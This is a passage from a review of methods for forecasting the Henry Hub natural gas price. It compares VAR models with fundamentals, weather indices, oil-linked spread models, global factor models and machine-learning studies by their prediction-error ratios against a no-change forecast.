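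| 6 | 0.900 | 0.845 | 0.94 | 0.941 |
| 9 | 0.855 | 0.794 | 0.93 | 0.819 |
| 12 | 0.837 | 0.758 | 0.91 | 0.798 |
| 15 | 0.836 | 0.762 | 0.91 | 0.802 |
| 18 | 0.843 | 0.783 | 0.93 | 0.808 |
| 24 | 0.871 | 0.851 | 0.98 | 0.782 |

Fundamentals reduced the MSPE by 9% at 12 and 15 months, or about 5% in RMSE, but by only 2% at 24 months. This timing is plausible because the current price already reflects most of what traders know about next month, and two years is long enough for companies to rebuild stocks and drill new wells. At 24 months, exponential smoothing had an MSPE 8% lower than the VAR's without using data on fundamentals.

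Over the full period, the VAR had the lowest ratio of any single method at six, 15 and 18 months, and it tied with futures at 12 months. EIA's 12-month ratio was lower, at 0.615, but it is not comparable because it covers only the years since 2005.

There is no significance test for the VAR's 9% improvement over the AR(1). Estimating five useless coefficients would have made the forecasts slightly worse, so the improvement is a little more impressive than it looks. But it depends on using one lag, which a forecaster in 1997 had no strong reason to choose. With lags selected by the Akaike criterion, the VAR's 12-month ratio was 0.870, compared with 0.827 for the matching price-only model, so adding fundamentals made the forecasts 5% worse. With shrinkage, adding fundamentals made the forecasts 2% better at 12 months and 4% worse at 24.

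At the 24-month horizon, the accuracy of the VAR and the price-only autoregression also rose and fell together over the years, as one would expect if most of the VAR's gain came from the price returning to its average.

### Models built to explain past prices

Economists have built several VARs of the US gas market to explain past price movements. Baumeister and colleagues took the variables from three of them, estimated each model with one lag and shrinkage, and evaluated the forecasts.

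- Arora and Lieskovsky (2013), in *Natural Gas and U.S. Economic Activity*, used production, industrial production and household gas consumption, all as growth over the past year.
- Wiggins and Etienne (2017), in *Turbulent times*, studied how the effects of supply and demand shocks changed between 1993 and 2015. The forecasting version uses monthly growth in production, stocks and industrial production, after removing seasonal patterns.
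- Winkler used gas rigs, production and industrial production in log-levels, with heating and cooling degree days as outside influences. The forecasting version makes the degree days part of the VAR. A second version replaces them and industrial production with total gas consumption.

| Model | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1), price only | 0.956 | 0.900 | 0.837 | 0.871 |
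| Baseline, shrunk | 0.926 | 0.852 | 0.766 | 0.850 |
| Arora and Lieskovsky | 0.950 | 0.903 | 0.854 | 0.906 |
| Wiggins and Etienne | 0.961 | 0.904 | 0.844 | 0.870 |
| Winkler | 0.909 | 0.861 | 0.820 | 0.906 |
| Winkler, with total consumption | 0.920 | 0.853 | 0.798 | 0.880 |

All of these models beat the no-change forecast at the horizons shown, but most are much less convincing as evidence for fundamentals when compared with the AR(1), which uses only past prices. At 12 months, the first two explanatory models were slightly less accurate than the AR(1), and at 24 months only the baseline model was clearly more accurate.

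All the models that beat the AR(1) at 12 months include the rig count, which the two that failed to beat it omit. Those two also use growth rates instead of levels, which could explain why they failed. But the baseline model with growth rates, which keeps the rig count, had a 12-month ratio of about 0.80, so growth rates alone do not explain the failure. Storage seems to matter less than expected. The model with total consumption has no storage variable and came within 4% of the baseline at 12 months, while the model with stocks but no rig count did worse than the AR(1). These comparisons change several variables at once, so they suggest but do not prove that the rig count helps forecast the price.

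This is compatible with Winkler's own finding that unexpected changes in drilling had no significant effect on the gas price. Wells produce for decades, so the effect of any one month's drilling is small and spread out. But a variable can help forecast the price without affecting it. If companies stop drilling because they expect low prices, the falling rig count is useful to a forecaster even if the reduced drilling never affects the market.

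A variable that explains past prices well can be useless for forecasting. Arora and Lieskovsky split the unexpected changes in the price from 1993 to 2012 by their source. Shocks to household demand accounted for 20% of the variance at one month and 32% at 12 months, while supply shocks accounted for 3% and 16%. The largest share, 77% at one month and 44% at 12, came from everything the model left out, including storage and the oil price. The model with household demand and supply beat the AR(1) only at one and three months, and only slightly. If a cold January raises both household demand and the price, demand explains the price, but a forecaster in December doesn't yet know that either will rise.

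The two purposes also call for different numbers of lags. The Akaike criterion suggested one lag for Winkler's model, but Winkler used six to capture slow responses such as the delay before drilling. Even with six lags and each month's actual weather, the typical unexplained monthly change in the price was about 11%. That figure comes from the data used to fit the model, so real forecasts one month ahead would have had larger errors.

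### Stochastic volatility

An ordinary VAR assumes that shocks are of the same typical size in every month. For gas this is plainly wrong, and Winkler noticed that large errors in the price and the rig count tended to come in clusters. Stochastic volatility lets the size of the shocks change. If h(t) is the logarithm of a shock's variance, then

h(t) = μ + ρ × [h(t−1) − μ] + σ × η(t)

where μ is its long-run average, ρ is the share of a turbulent spell that carries over to the next month, σ sets how quickly volatility can change, and η(t) is random. Baumeister and colleagues used a version in which a few common factors drive the turbulence that hits several variables together, and each variable also has a volatility of its own. Their rule for the number of factors allows three in the six-variable baseline and one in a four-variable model.

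Allowing for changing volatility affects the central forecast because it changes how much each month counts in the estimation. A month in which shocks are typically twice as large gets a quarter of the weight. This weighting makes sense if turbulent months contain mostly noise, but they are also the months when gas prices spike and fall back. Giving them less weight therefore probably slows the estimated return to the average and moves the forecast closer to no change. The slope in Chinn and Coibion's 12-month futures regression also fell when turbulent months counted for less.

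| Model | 12 months, constant volatility | 12 months, changing volatility | 24 months, constant volatility | 24 months, changing volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.766 | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.944 |
| Arora and Lieskovsky | 0.854 | 0.851 | 0.906 | 0.777 |
| Wiggins and Etienne | 0.844 | 0.865 | 0.870 | 0.792 |
| Winkler | 0.820 | 0.903 | 0.906 | 0.979 |
| Winkler, with total consumption | 0.798 | 0.864 | 0.880 | 0.951 |

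The three models in log-levels became less accurate at both horizons, and at 24 months they lost most of their advantage over the no-change forecast. The two models in growth rates improved at long horizons, one of them greatly. Baumeister and colleagues rejected the explanation that changing volatility helps small models and hurts large ones, because the version of Winkler's model with total consumption also has four variables and became less accurate. They suggest that the growth rates are responsible but do not identify the mechanism.

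The ratio of 0.777 is the lowest of any single method at 24 months, but it is weak evidence for stochastic volatility because it is the best of about 60 results, and exponential smoothing reached 0.782 with a fixed weight and no economic data. At 12 months, neither growth-rate model beat the AR(1), even with stochastic volatility. Gao and colleagues also found that stochastic volatility did little to improve central forecasts from their models of past prices, though their longest horizon was nine months.

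### Exports of liquefied gas

None of these models includes exports of liquefied natural gas (LNG), now a major source of demand. The United States began exporting LNG on a large scale in 2016, so a model estimated on data since 1976 would have had only a few years of data for estimating their effect. The baseline VAR captures exports indirectly, once they have reduced the gas in storage or raised the price.

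Winkler shows that US liquefaction plants ran close to full capacity from 2016 onward, except during the pandemic, so exports depended mainly on how many plants existed. Companies announce new plants years before they open. Analysts and futures traders can use these plans, which a VAR estimated only on past data leaves out.

Forecasters who know about new export plants can still get the price wrong, because producers know about them too and can raise output. EIA's *We expect Henry Hub natural gas spot prices to fall slightly* (2026) attributed January's high price forecast for 2027 mainly to demand from LNG plants. EIA has since cut that forecast by more than a third because it now expects production to outgrow domestic demand and exports combined.

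Two recent studies do not show how much export data would improve forecasts. Anderl and Caporale explain past prices rather than forecast them. They attribute about 40% of the variation in the gas price to changes in expectations, which they measure from futures prices at all maturities after removing an estimated risk premium. *Liquid Neural Network Models for Natural Gas Spot Price Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) forecasts prices from financial data alone, and describes the lack of data on storage, pipeline flows, LNG exports and rig activity as its most important limitation.

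## How much weather information adds

Unusual weather causes many of the sharpest moves in the gas price, but a forecaster has only past weather and meteorologists' forecasts to work with. The most detailed test of how much this information helps at Henry Hub is in a doctoral thesis, *The Econometrics of Energy Demand* (Thomas, 2020). Thomas found that adding a temperature index to a VAR cut its MSPE by 5 to 15%, though the test covered only five years.

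### How researchers measure the weather

Degree days turn temperature into a rough measure of the energy people need for heating and cooling. For a day with an average temperature of T degrees Fahrenheit,

heating degree days = 65 − T if T is below 65, and otherwise zero

cooling degree days = T − 65 if T is above 65, and otherwise zero

In EIA's examples, a day that averages 40°F has 25 heating degree days, and one that averages 78°F has 13 cooling degree days.

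National averages of heating degree days give more weight to places where more people live. If nine million people have a day with 10 heating degree days and one million have a day with 30, the weighted average is 12, while the simple average of the two places is 20. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) weights its averages this way to reflect what the average resident experiences, but warns that degree days do not necessarily match energy use.

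The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) combines the weighted heating and cooling figures into the Residential Energy Demand Temperature Index, which Baumeister and colleagues use as the weather variable in their baseline VAR. The index goes back to 1895, and the U.S. Climate Resilience Toolkit's *Residential Energy Demand Temperature Index* recommends it for explaining why household energy demand differs from year to year.

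A temperature anomaly is the difference between the actual temperature and the long-term average for that time of year. Traders expect heating degree days to rise every winter, whereas an anomaly shows only the unexpected part of the weather. None of these measures includes wind, although Baumeister and colleagues note that calm summer weather makes power companies burn more gas to replace wind power.

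### From a cold month to a higher price

EIA estimates that household gas use rises by 0.86 Bcf/d for each degree the temperature drops, so a January three degrees colder than normal adds about 80 Bcf, and much of that gas has to come out of storage. Harvey (2024) reports that US storage held 3,480 Bcf at the end of December 2023, a five-year high for the date, after a month with 11% fewer heating degree days than the five-year average. Two weeks into a much colder January, storage held 300 Bcf less. Stocks fall every January, so the cold accounts for only part of that drop.

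Weather over a whole winter can set the price for months. *Natural gas prices and the extreme winters of 2011/12 and 2013/14* (2015) describes two such winters. The first was exceptionally warm and ended with the month furthest above its normal temperature in the United States since 1895. It left a record surplus in storage, and the price fell to an 11-year low in April 2012. The second winter was unusually cold. It used up the surplus and pushed prices to their highest level since 2008.

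Severe cold also cuts supply by freezing wells. The American Gas Association's *Special Edition* (2025) puts the loss at 16.5 Bcf/d during a storm in January 2024. In early January 2025, production fell in every US region within four days, by 9.4% in Texas and 3.8% in the Northeast.

Degree days capture these losses poorly. A fall from 60°F to 50°F adds ten heating degree days, and so does a fall from 30°F to 20°F, but only the second can freeze a well. Hurricanes also interrupt production and transport, in a season with little heating demand to measure.

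### Explaining a price and forecasting it

Temperature changes coincide with moves in the spot price more often than any other factor does, according to EIA analysis reported in Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Northeast natural gas spot price sensitive to temperature change*. *Understanding Gas Price Shocks* (Colombo and Toni, 2025) uses temperature to identify past changes in demand in the United States and the euro area. The gas price cannot affect the weather, so a price rise that follows a cold spell must be a result of the cold. A summary of the work, *Gas Prices and the Macroeconomy*, reports that demand responds less to price than supply does, so supply disruptions cause larger price swings than changes in demand do. In the United States, the coldest spells also cut supply, which makes it harder to isolate changes in demand with this method.

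EIA's price equation can be used to estimate the forecast error that comes from not knowing future temperatures. The equation has a coefficient of 0.043 for each extra heating degree day, which means that the cold of January 2014, when temperatures were 3.8 degrees below normal, raised the price by 18%. A forecaster who had the right equation but assumed normal weather would have forecast a price 15% too low for that reason alone. Two thirds of the effect carries over each month, so the price would still have been 11% higher in February and 7% higher in March.

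The error in January 2026 was much larger. Climavision (2026), a company that sells weather forecasts, puts the price before that month's polar vortex at about $2.80. Using that price as a forecast of January's average gave a figure $4.92 too low.

Short-range weather forecasts are of limited help in predicting the price because traders have them too. Energy traders follow temperature forecasts two to four weeks ahead, and according to the study of the two extreme winters, the market reacts quickly when those forecasts change. The price has therefore already risen by the time a forecaster reads that the next two weeks will be cold.

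### The test of a temperature index

Thomas therefore used only temperatures that had already occurred. His index adds up the heating degree days since October 1 and subtracts the average total that earlier winters had reached by the same date:

index on day d = total since October 1 − average total by day d in earlier winters

If this winter has accumulated 1,500 degree days by the end of December and earlier winters averaged 1,300 by the same date, the index is 200. A normal January leaves it at 200, so the index still reflects the cold December at the end of the winter. It returns to zero in summer.

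He added this index to a Bayesian VAR with four variables: the real Henry Hub price, the real oil price, gas production and gas consumption. The data began in January 1997. He reconstructed the production and consumption figures as first published, but did not have to do this for temperature, which is available immediately and is never revised. The forecasts ran from August 2013 to August 2018, at horizons of one to 12 months.

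The first two columns of results show the MSPE divided by that of the no-change forecast. The last two show the MSPE with the index divided by that of the same model without it. The "other versions" allow for changing volatility, more frequent extreme shocks, or both.

| Horizon (months) | VAR without temperature | VAR with index | Effect of index | Effect in three other versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
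| 1 | 1.053 | 1.002 | 0.95 | 0.99 to 1.01 |
| 3 | 0.929 | 0.834 | 0.90 | 0.90 to 0.95 |
| 6 | 0.779 | 0.660 | 0.85 | 0.92 to 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.637 | 0.555 | 0.87 | 0.86 to 0.92 |
| 12 | 0.529 | 0.490 | 0.93 | 0.86 to 0.95 |

In the plain VAR, the index improved the forecasts at all five horizons, and each gain is significant at the 10% level. The gains at three, nine and 12 months also appear in the other three versions. The six-month gain, the largest in the plain VAR, disappears in two of them, and the one-month gain disappears in all three.

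When Thomas used ordinary heating degree days instead of the index, the MSPE rose by 33% to 61%. Raw degree days mostly follow the seasons, and he argues that the consumption figures already contain their useful information, so the extra coefficients add only estimation error.

The ratios relative to the no-change forecast are less reliable than the measured effect of the index. The 12-month ratio of 0.49 is far below the 0.76 that the best VAR of Baumeister and colleagues achieved over 27 years, but this test covers only five winters, the first of which was the extreme winter of 2013/14. An autoregression with 12 lags had a 12-month ratio of 1.59 in this test and 1.00 in the 27-year test, so the period was clearly unusual.

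The VAR without temperature also did far better with first-published data than with revised data. Its 12-month ratio was 0.53 compared with 0.92, a gap about six times the gain from temperature at that horizon. Thomas takes this as support for using real-time data, but the result is strange because revised figures should be closer to the truth. The index helped with both kinds of data, cutting the MSPE by 3 to 12% with revised data.

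Two choices may have inflated the gain. He reports results for 12 lags because they were the most accurate, which a forecaster in 2013 could not have known. The equation also includes the current month's temperature, so forecasting next January's price requires a value for next January's temperature. He writes that he does not forecast the weather, but he does not specify what he used instead. Actual temperatures would have given the model an unfair advantage, but he probably did not use them, because that advantage should be greatest one month ahead, where the gain was smallest.

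No independent team has repeated the test. Thomas wrote the abstract *The informativeness of temperature data to forecast natural gas prices in real-time* and co-wrote *Real-time demand in natural gas price forecasting* (Moussa, Thomas and Sévi, 2023), which addresses the same question.

### Exchanging one weather measure for another

In the baseline VAR of Baumeister and colleagues, temperature anomalies and other weather measures worked as well as the NOAA index. This shows only that the measures are interchangeable, so weather may still improve the forecast. Measuring what weather adds would require removing it from the model and keeping the other five variables, and the article reports no such test.

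The baseline would probably lose little without any weather variable. One of the replacements in the exchange was degree days measured relative to the historical average for the month. Because the team filled in the missing latest month with a ten-year average, that variable is always close to zero at the start of a forecast. The model has only one lag, so the variable can hardly move the forecast, yet this version did as well as the original.

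Winkler's two models suggest the same conclusion. At forecast horizons of six months or more, the version with total gas consumption and no weather variable was slightly more accurate than the version with degree days. But consumption depends on the weather, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weather information either.

These results are compatible with the gain Thomas found. His index was up to date, covered the whole winter and entered the model with 12 lags, whereas the baseline VAR effectively had no new information about the latest month's weather. The baseline also includes storage, which already reflects past cold. Thomas left storage out after finding it barely changed the 12-month ratio, and he reports no model with both storage and temperature. Some of his gain might therefore disappear in a model with good storage data.

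### Last winter's weather and next winter's

Past weather can stay useful for months because storage takes months to refill. If a cold winter leaves stocks 300 Bcf lower at the end of March, companies have to inject an extra 1.4 Bcf/d until the end of October to catch up. Traders know this in March, so the price is already higher, but a temperature index can help explain why. Suppose gas costs $5.00 in March, when $3.50 would be normal. The gap should close as storage refills if a cold winter caused it, but it may last if new export plants did. A model fitted only to past prices gives the same forecast in both cases, while a model with the index can forecast a faster fall after a cold winter.

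Next winter's weather is hard to forecast. NOAA's seasonal outlooks give only the odds of a warmer or colder season than normal, and for large parts of the country they often show equal chances. Meteorologists also watch the Arctic Oscillation, a pattern of air pressure whose positive phase usually brings mild winters to the eastern United States. It was positive in the unusually warm winter of 2011/12 and generally positive in the unusually cold one of 2013/14, when a ridge of high pressure over Alaska sent Siberian air south. Even a perfect forecast of the oscillation would therefore have suggested a mild winter both times.

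By a rough calculation, a seasonal outlook could improve a price forecast only slightly. The outlook removes a share of the squared error roughly equal to the share that weather causes times the share of the variation in weather that the outlook predicts. Arora and Lieskovsky attributed 32% of the unexpected variation in the gas price at 12 months to household demand, which depends heavily on temperature. An outlook that has a correlation of 0.3 with the actual temperature predicts 0.3², or 9%, of the variation in temperature, so it would cut the MSPE by about 3%, compared with about a third for a perfect outlook.

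## Models that tie the gas price to oil and world markets

Weather and storage move the Henry Hub price around an underlying level, which depended heavily on the oil price until the late 2000s. Forecasts that the gas price would return to its usual relation with the oil price were accurate until January 2009. Their errors were then so large that, over the whole period from 1997 to 2024, their mean squared prediction error (MSPE) at 12 months was 52% larger than that of the no-change forecast.

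### Why gas used to follow oil

Many power plants and factories once had boilers that could burn either gas or residual fuel oil, the heavy product left after refining. Their operators bought whichever was cheaper, so when gas was cheaper, demand for it rose and pushed up its price. The world market set the price of crude oil, so most of the adjustment between the two fuels was in the price of gas.

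The energy industry turned this into rules of thumb, which Brown and Yücel (2007), in *What Drives Natural Gas Prices?*, compared with actual prices. A barrel of West Texas Intermediate (WTI), the US benchmark crude, contains about 5.8 million Btu. If energy cost the same in either form, the gas price would be about a sixth of the price of a barrel. In the 1990s it was closer to a tenth. A more careful rule, burner-tip parity, compares what the fuels cost at the boiler. It allows for the discount on residual fuel oil and about 50 cents to move gas from the hub to the user:

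gas price = 0.1511 × oil price − 0.50

With oil at $50 a barrel, this rule gives a gas price of $7.06, compared with $8.33 under the one-sixth rule and $5.00 under the one-tenth rule. A simple regression on weekly prices from 1994 to mid-2006 gives $6.97.

### Cointegration and its limits

Two prices are cointegrated if each wanders without returning to a fixed level, but some combination of them keeps returning to its average. To test for this, researchers first estimate a long-run relation:

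gas price = a + b × oil price + gap

If the gap tends to close, they estimate how fast gas moves to close it:

weekly change in gas price = c × last week's gap + other influences

Brown and Yücel estimated b at 0.14, so a $1 rise in the oil price eventually raised the gas price by 14 cents. They estimated c at −0.08, so the gas price closed 8% of the remaining gap each week and 90% of the original gap in about half a year. When they accounted for weather, storage and hurricane damage, the rate rose to 18% a week. Roberts (2019), in *Revisiting the Drivers of Natural Gas Prices*, repeated the analysis and confirmed the relation for June 1997 to June 2007.

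Forecasters already had reasons to be careful. Brown and Yücel found cointegration in data starting in 1994 but not in data starting in 1997. The faster adjustment also depends on knowing the weather and hurricane damage, which nobody knows in advance.

Ramberg and Parsons (2010), in *The Weak Tie Between Natural Gas and Oil Prices*, found that the gas price was almost twice as volatile as the oil price, with many brief spikes that oil did not share. The long-run relation between the two prices also changed. The price of a barrel of oil ranged from 2.5 to 36 times the price of a million Btu of gas. The ratio rose from just under 6 to more than 36 in the first eight months of 2009 and was still above 21 at the end of 2010.

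People who said gas had "decoupled" from oil could have meant that the two prices had temporarily departed from their usual relation, that they had moved permanently to a new one, or that they were no longer related. Forecasting a return to the old relation makes sense only in the first case, but all three look the same in the first few months.

### How a spread model makes a forecast

The price-spread model of Baumeister and colleagues uses the gap between the two prices to forecast the change in the gas price:

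expected log change over *h* months = α + β × (log gas price − log oil price)

They divided the oil price by 5.8 to put it in dollars per MMBtu, estimated α and β on data from 1993 onward, and subtracted expected inflation to get a real price.

Suppose that gas normally costs 70% as much as oil per unit of energy and that half of any log gap between the gas price and its normal level closes within a year, so β is −0.5. (Both numbers are invented, and the example ignores inflation.) With oil at $29 a barrel, or $5.00 per MMBtu, the normal gas price is $3.50. If gas currently costs $6.00, the 12-month forecast is $4.58. The model is useful when a cold snap has raised the price of gas but not of oil.

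Now suppose that oil costs $100 a barrel, or $17.24 per MMBtu, while gas costs $4.00. The normal gas price is $12.07, and the forecast is $6.95. If shale gas has ended the old relation and gas stays at $4.00, the forecast is $2.95 too high.

### Shale gas and exports

Stock and Zaragoza-Watkins (2024), in *The Market and Climate Implications of U.S. LNG Exports*, divide the history into four periods. They use futures prices for delivery in three months, which leave out most brief spikes, and their data end in November 2023.

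| Period | What linked or separated the markets | Long-run rise in gas price per $1 rise in oil | Evidence of cointegration |
|---|---|---|---|
| To April 2006 | Boilers could burn gas or oil | 17.8 cents | Clear |
| April 2006 to January 2010 | Shale output grew and power plants gave up oil | 7.6 cents | Mixed |
| January 2010 to May 2016 | Surplus shale gas could not leave North America | – | None |
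| From May 2016 | Exports of liquefied natural gas (LNG) | 6.9 or 12.2 cents | Moderate |

Changes in oil use and gas supply weakened the old link between oil and gas prices. US power plants generated almost half as much electricity from oil in 2006 as in 2005, and by 2010 oil supplied less than 2% of the total. Meanwhile, large volumes of shale gas reached the market, first from Louisiana's Haynesville formation and then from the Marcellus in Pennsylvania. Export terminals take years to build, so producers had to sell the gas in North America at whatever price would clear the market.

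The first LNG cargo left in February 2016, and by 2023 exports accounted for 18% of production. Many Asian contracts tie the price of LNG to oil. An American exporter receives the foreign price less the cost of liquefying, shipping and regasifying the gas. Industry analysts put that cost at about $4.00 in 2019. Stock and Zaragoza-Watkins argue that LNG exports have reconnected the Henry Hub price to the oil price.

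The statistical case is weaker than the 12.2-cent estimate suggests. That estimate comes from a regression that fixes the export cost at $4.00. Estimating that cost from the data lowers the figure to 6.9 cents, and the unrestricted test supports cointegration only at the 10% level.

They consider 12.2 cents a good match for a theoretical value of 12.7, which they get by lowering the energy-parity value of 17.2 to reflect the efficiency of modern gas plants. But it seems they should have raised it instead, which would give about 23 cents, because a plant that gets more electricity from each unit of gas can afford to pay more for it.

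The timing is also awkward, because when they estimated the break dates from the data, the latest period began in November 2014, 15 months before the first cargo. They suggest that pipeline exports to Mexico could explain this. But the oil price was collapsing at the time, which would have narrowed the gap between oil and gas prices without any change in the gas market.

### The forecasting record

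The table gives MSPE ratios from Baumeister and colleagues for February 1997 to February 2024. The two-variable model is a BVAR of gas and oil prices with 12 lags, which was the most accurate version at the 12-month horizon. The last two columns show the one-lag BVAR with production, rigs, storage and demand, first without and then with the oil price.

| Horizon (months) | Spread model | Spread model with two regimes | Gas and oil BVAR | AR(1), gas price only | Fundamentals | Fundamentals and oil |
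|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.987 | 1.270 | 0.991 | 0.987 | 0.969 | 0.971 |
| 3 | 1.057 | 0.956 | 0.947 | 0.956 | 0.926 | 0.936 |
| 6 | 1.175 | 0.988 | 0.891 | 0.900 | 0.852 | 0.873 |
| 9 | 1.369 | 1.042 | 0.871 | 0.855 | 0.804 | 0.844 |
| 12 | 1.516 | 1.093 | 0.899 | 0.837 | 0.766 | 0.839 |
| 18 | 1.483 | 1.290 | 0.978 | 0.843 | 0.785 | 0.931 |
| 24 | 1.332 | 1.290 | 1.040 | 0.871 | 0.850 | 1.055 |

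The spread model's 12-month ratio of 1.516 includes the years before 2009, when the model did well, so its ratio since then must be even higher.

The two-variable BVAR, which does not force the gas price back toward a fixed relation with oil, beat the no-change forecast at horizons of up to 21 months. This does not show that oil is useful, because the BVAR was only 1% more accurate than an AR(1) of the gas price alone at three and six months, and less accurate from nine months on. A 12-lag BVAR with oil had an MSPE 4% lower than its price-only counterpart at 12 months but 13% higher at 24 months.

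Adding oil to the fundamentals model raised its MSPE by 10% at 12 months and 24% at 24 months. Choosing the number of lags with the Akaike criterion made the increase smaller, with MSPE ratios of 0.820 at 12 months and 0.973 at 24 months, compared with 0.810 and 0.883 for the same model without oil.

### Why a good fit did not last

The spread model fitted the 1990s and early 2000s because fuel switching tied the two prices together. Its coefficients described that market but not how long it would last. From the end of 2008 to the end of 2010, oil rose from $32 to $91 a barrel while gas fell from $5.44 to $4.23. The model's normal gas price is proportional to the oil price, so the normal price nearly tripled while the actual price fell, and the model made large errors, mostly in the same direction.

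Re-estimating the model every month corrected this only slowly. In January 2009 the sample contained 16 years of data from before the break, and four years later those years still made up four fifths of it. A 12-month price change also takes a year to observe, so throughout 2009 the sample included no 12-month changes that began after the break. The no-change forecast avoided both problems because it uses only the current price.

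Testing for cointegration would not have given a reliable warning either. Ramberg and Parsons had data up to 2010 and still found the two prices cointegrated over their whole sample. In *Modeling UK Natural Gas Prices when Gas Prices Periodically Decouple*, Asche, Oglend and Osmundsen (2015) warn that standard error-correction models can give wrong answers about cointegration when the gas price periodically stops following the oil price.

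Baumeister and colleagues also tried a model that switches between two regimes, one with cointegration and one without. Each regime has its own α, β and volatility, and the model estimates the probability of switching between them. This cut the 12-month ratio from 1.516 to 1.093, still above 1. The model still needs months of data to detect a new regime, and LNG exports may have created a relation that neither regime describes.

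### Forecasts from global economic data

Ferrari, Ravazzolo and Vespignani (2021), in *Forecasting Energy Commodity Prices*, looked beyond oil to about 200 quarterly series from 33 economies, including output, inflation, interest rates, exchange rates and share prices. They had more series than quarters of data, which ruled out an ordinary regression, so they summarized the series in eight common factors and forced about a third of the links between series and factors to be zero. They then forecast the gas price from its last value and the latest values of the factors.

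In a test covering 2000 to 2018, the version that modeled gas, oil and coal prices together had mean squared prediction error (MSPE) ratios for gas of 0.922, 0.772, 0.801 and 0.902 at one to four quarters ahead. A plain autoregression had ratios of 1.24 to 1.35, so the factors made the forecasts much more accurate.

These results are weak evidence about Henry Hub because the forecasts were for a World Bank index that combines US, European and Japanese gas prices. The oil-linked contracts common in Europe and Japan usually follow average oil prices over earlier months, which may have made the index easier to forecast than a spot price. Ferrari and colleagues also used revised data rather than the figures available at the time.

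Their benchmark, the latest quarterly average, was also out of date. If the index followed a random walk, using the average for the quarter's last month instead would cut the MSPE by about 33% at one quarter, 13% at two, 8% at three and 6% at four. The reported 8% gain at one quarter is therefore unimpressive, but the gains of 20% or more at two and three quarters are too large to explain this way.

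### Whether world gas prices now help

Stock and Zaragoza-Watkins forecast the gas price from November 2023 with and without a link to oil. After four years, the forecast with the link was $1.60 (54%) higher, which implies about $4.60 with the link and $3.00 without it. The forecast with the link reached its higher level within about six months. The actual average price for 2025 ($3.53) and the likely average for 2026 ($3.37) are both closer to the forecast without the link.

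The closure of the Strait of Hormuz on February 28, 2026, tested the link between Henry Hub and world gas prices much more sharply, because it cut off about a fifth of the world's LNG supply. By late April, European gas futures had risen 35% to $14.80 and the East Asian benchmark had risen 51% to $16.02, according to EIA's *International LNG prices rise amid Strait of Hormuz closure* (2026). Henry Hub futures had fallen 9%. US export terminals were already running at 94% of their permitted maximum in March, so they could not ship much more gas however high foreign prices went.

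The link is also weak when foreign prices fall moderately. Argus Media notes that buyers treat liquefaction fees as a sunk cost, since they must pay them whether or not they take the gas. They keep exporting as long as the foreign price covers the gas and its transport. Stock and Zaragoza-Watkins cite estimates that shipping gas to Europe and regasifying it costs about $2.10. With US gas at $2.77 in April 2026, the European price would have had to fall from almost $15 to about $4.90 before exporters had a reason to stop. Above that level, changes in the European price have little immediate effect on demand for US gas.

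Studies that find a connection between gas prices and oil or world markets mostly describe past prices rather than test forecasts. Chiappini, Jégourel and Raymond (2019), in *Towards a worldwide integrated market?*, found US and European gas prices cointegrated from 2004 to 2018, but only after allowing for several breaks, which a forecaster would have had to predict. *Liquid Neural Network Models for Natural Gas Spot Price Time-Series Forecasting* reports that oil was one of the few variables whose correlation with Henry Hub was not weak from 2015 to 2025, but this is also an in-sample result.

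Shorter-run correlations can be even less dependable. Global LNG Hub's *Global gas price correlation strengthens as LNG links regional markets* (2026) reported that Henry Hub had moved more closely with European and Asian prices in January 2026 than a year earlier, but within two months Henry Hub and those prices were moving in opposite directions.

Baumeister and colleagues found a more relevant hint that gas prices had reconnected with oil. When they selected 12-month forecasting models by recent accuracy, they stopped selecting spread models after the break but occasionally selected two-variable models of gas and oil again in later years. High foreign gas prices could also affect Henry Hub more strongly over several years, by encouraging companies to build export terminals.

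## Machine-learning studies

There is no clear evidence that any machine-learning model has beaten the no-change forecast of the Henry Hub price at six months or more, even though these models can fit nonlinear or changing relations, such as the price's intermittent link with oil. Most published tests cover forecasts only a day or a few weeks ahead, and several don't include a no-change forecast for comparison. The 60 methods that Baumeister and colleagues compared over 27 years include no neural networks or methods based on decision trees.

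### What four studies tested

A neural network turns its inputs into a forecast through layers of small calculations. Training adjusts the weights in those calculations to reduce errors on past data. A recurrent network processes a series in order and keeps a running summary of it. The most common kind, long short-term memory (LSTM), learns how much of the summary to keep at each step.

*Liquid Neural Network Models for Natural Gas Spot Price Time-Series Forecasting* uses recurrent networks that can discard old information at different speeds. In the most accurate version, a large price move makes the network discard it sooner. Its inputs are the last 30 days of about 30 variables, including oil prices, bond yields and nuclear outages, and it forecasts the next day's percentage change in the spot price.

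*Drilling Deeper*, by Bajatovic, Erdemlioglu and Gradojevic, compares a random forest with a neural network that has two hidden layers but no running summary. A random forest averages the forecasts of many decision trees, each grown on a random sample of the data. The inputs were the prices of oil, refined fuels and electricity, plus New York temperatures.

The other two studies split the price series into slow and fast components, a step called signal decomposition, and forecast each component separately. *Forecasting Natural Gas Prices Using Wavelets, Time Series, and Artificial Neural Networks* (Jin and Kim, 2015) used wavelets, which are short wave-shaped curves of different lengths. *Multi-step Natural Gas Price Forecasting using Ensemble Empirical Mode Decomposition* (Gandhi and Márton, 2024) used a method that draws smooth curves through the peaks and troughs of the series. Gandhi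 and Márton trained a separate LSTM on each component and added up the forecasts.

| Study | Data | Horizon | Test period | Error of the network | Error of the benchmark | No-change forecast scored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Liquid Neural Network Models for Natural Gas Spot Price Time-Series Forecasting* | Daily, 2015–2025 | 1 day | 160 days, mid-2020 to August 2025 | RMSE 7.84 percentage points | 61.12 (linear regression), 8.13 (LSTM) | No |
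| Bajatovic and colleagues, first test | Daily, March 2015 to January 2020 | 1 day | Last 122 days | MSPE about 4 to 6% below the benchmarks | Random walk and linear regression | Yes |
| Bajatovic and colleagues, second test | Daily, January 2020 to July 2022 | 1 day | Last 60 days or so | RMSE 16% below the benchmark | Linear regression | No |
| Jin and Kim | Weekly, 2000–2013 | 1 to 4 weeks | About 100 weeks, 2012 and 2013 | RMSE $0.263 at 4 weeks | $0.307 (network without wavelets) | No |
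| Gandhi and Márton | Daily, 2000 to June 2022 | 30 to 90 trading days | Dates not given | RMSE $0.27 to $0.45 | $0.57 to $1.15 (LSTM without decomposition) | No |

### Small gains over a fair benchmark

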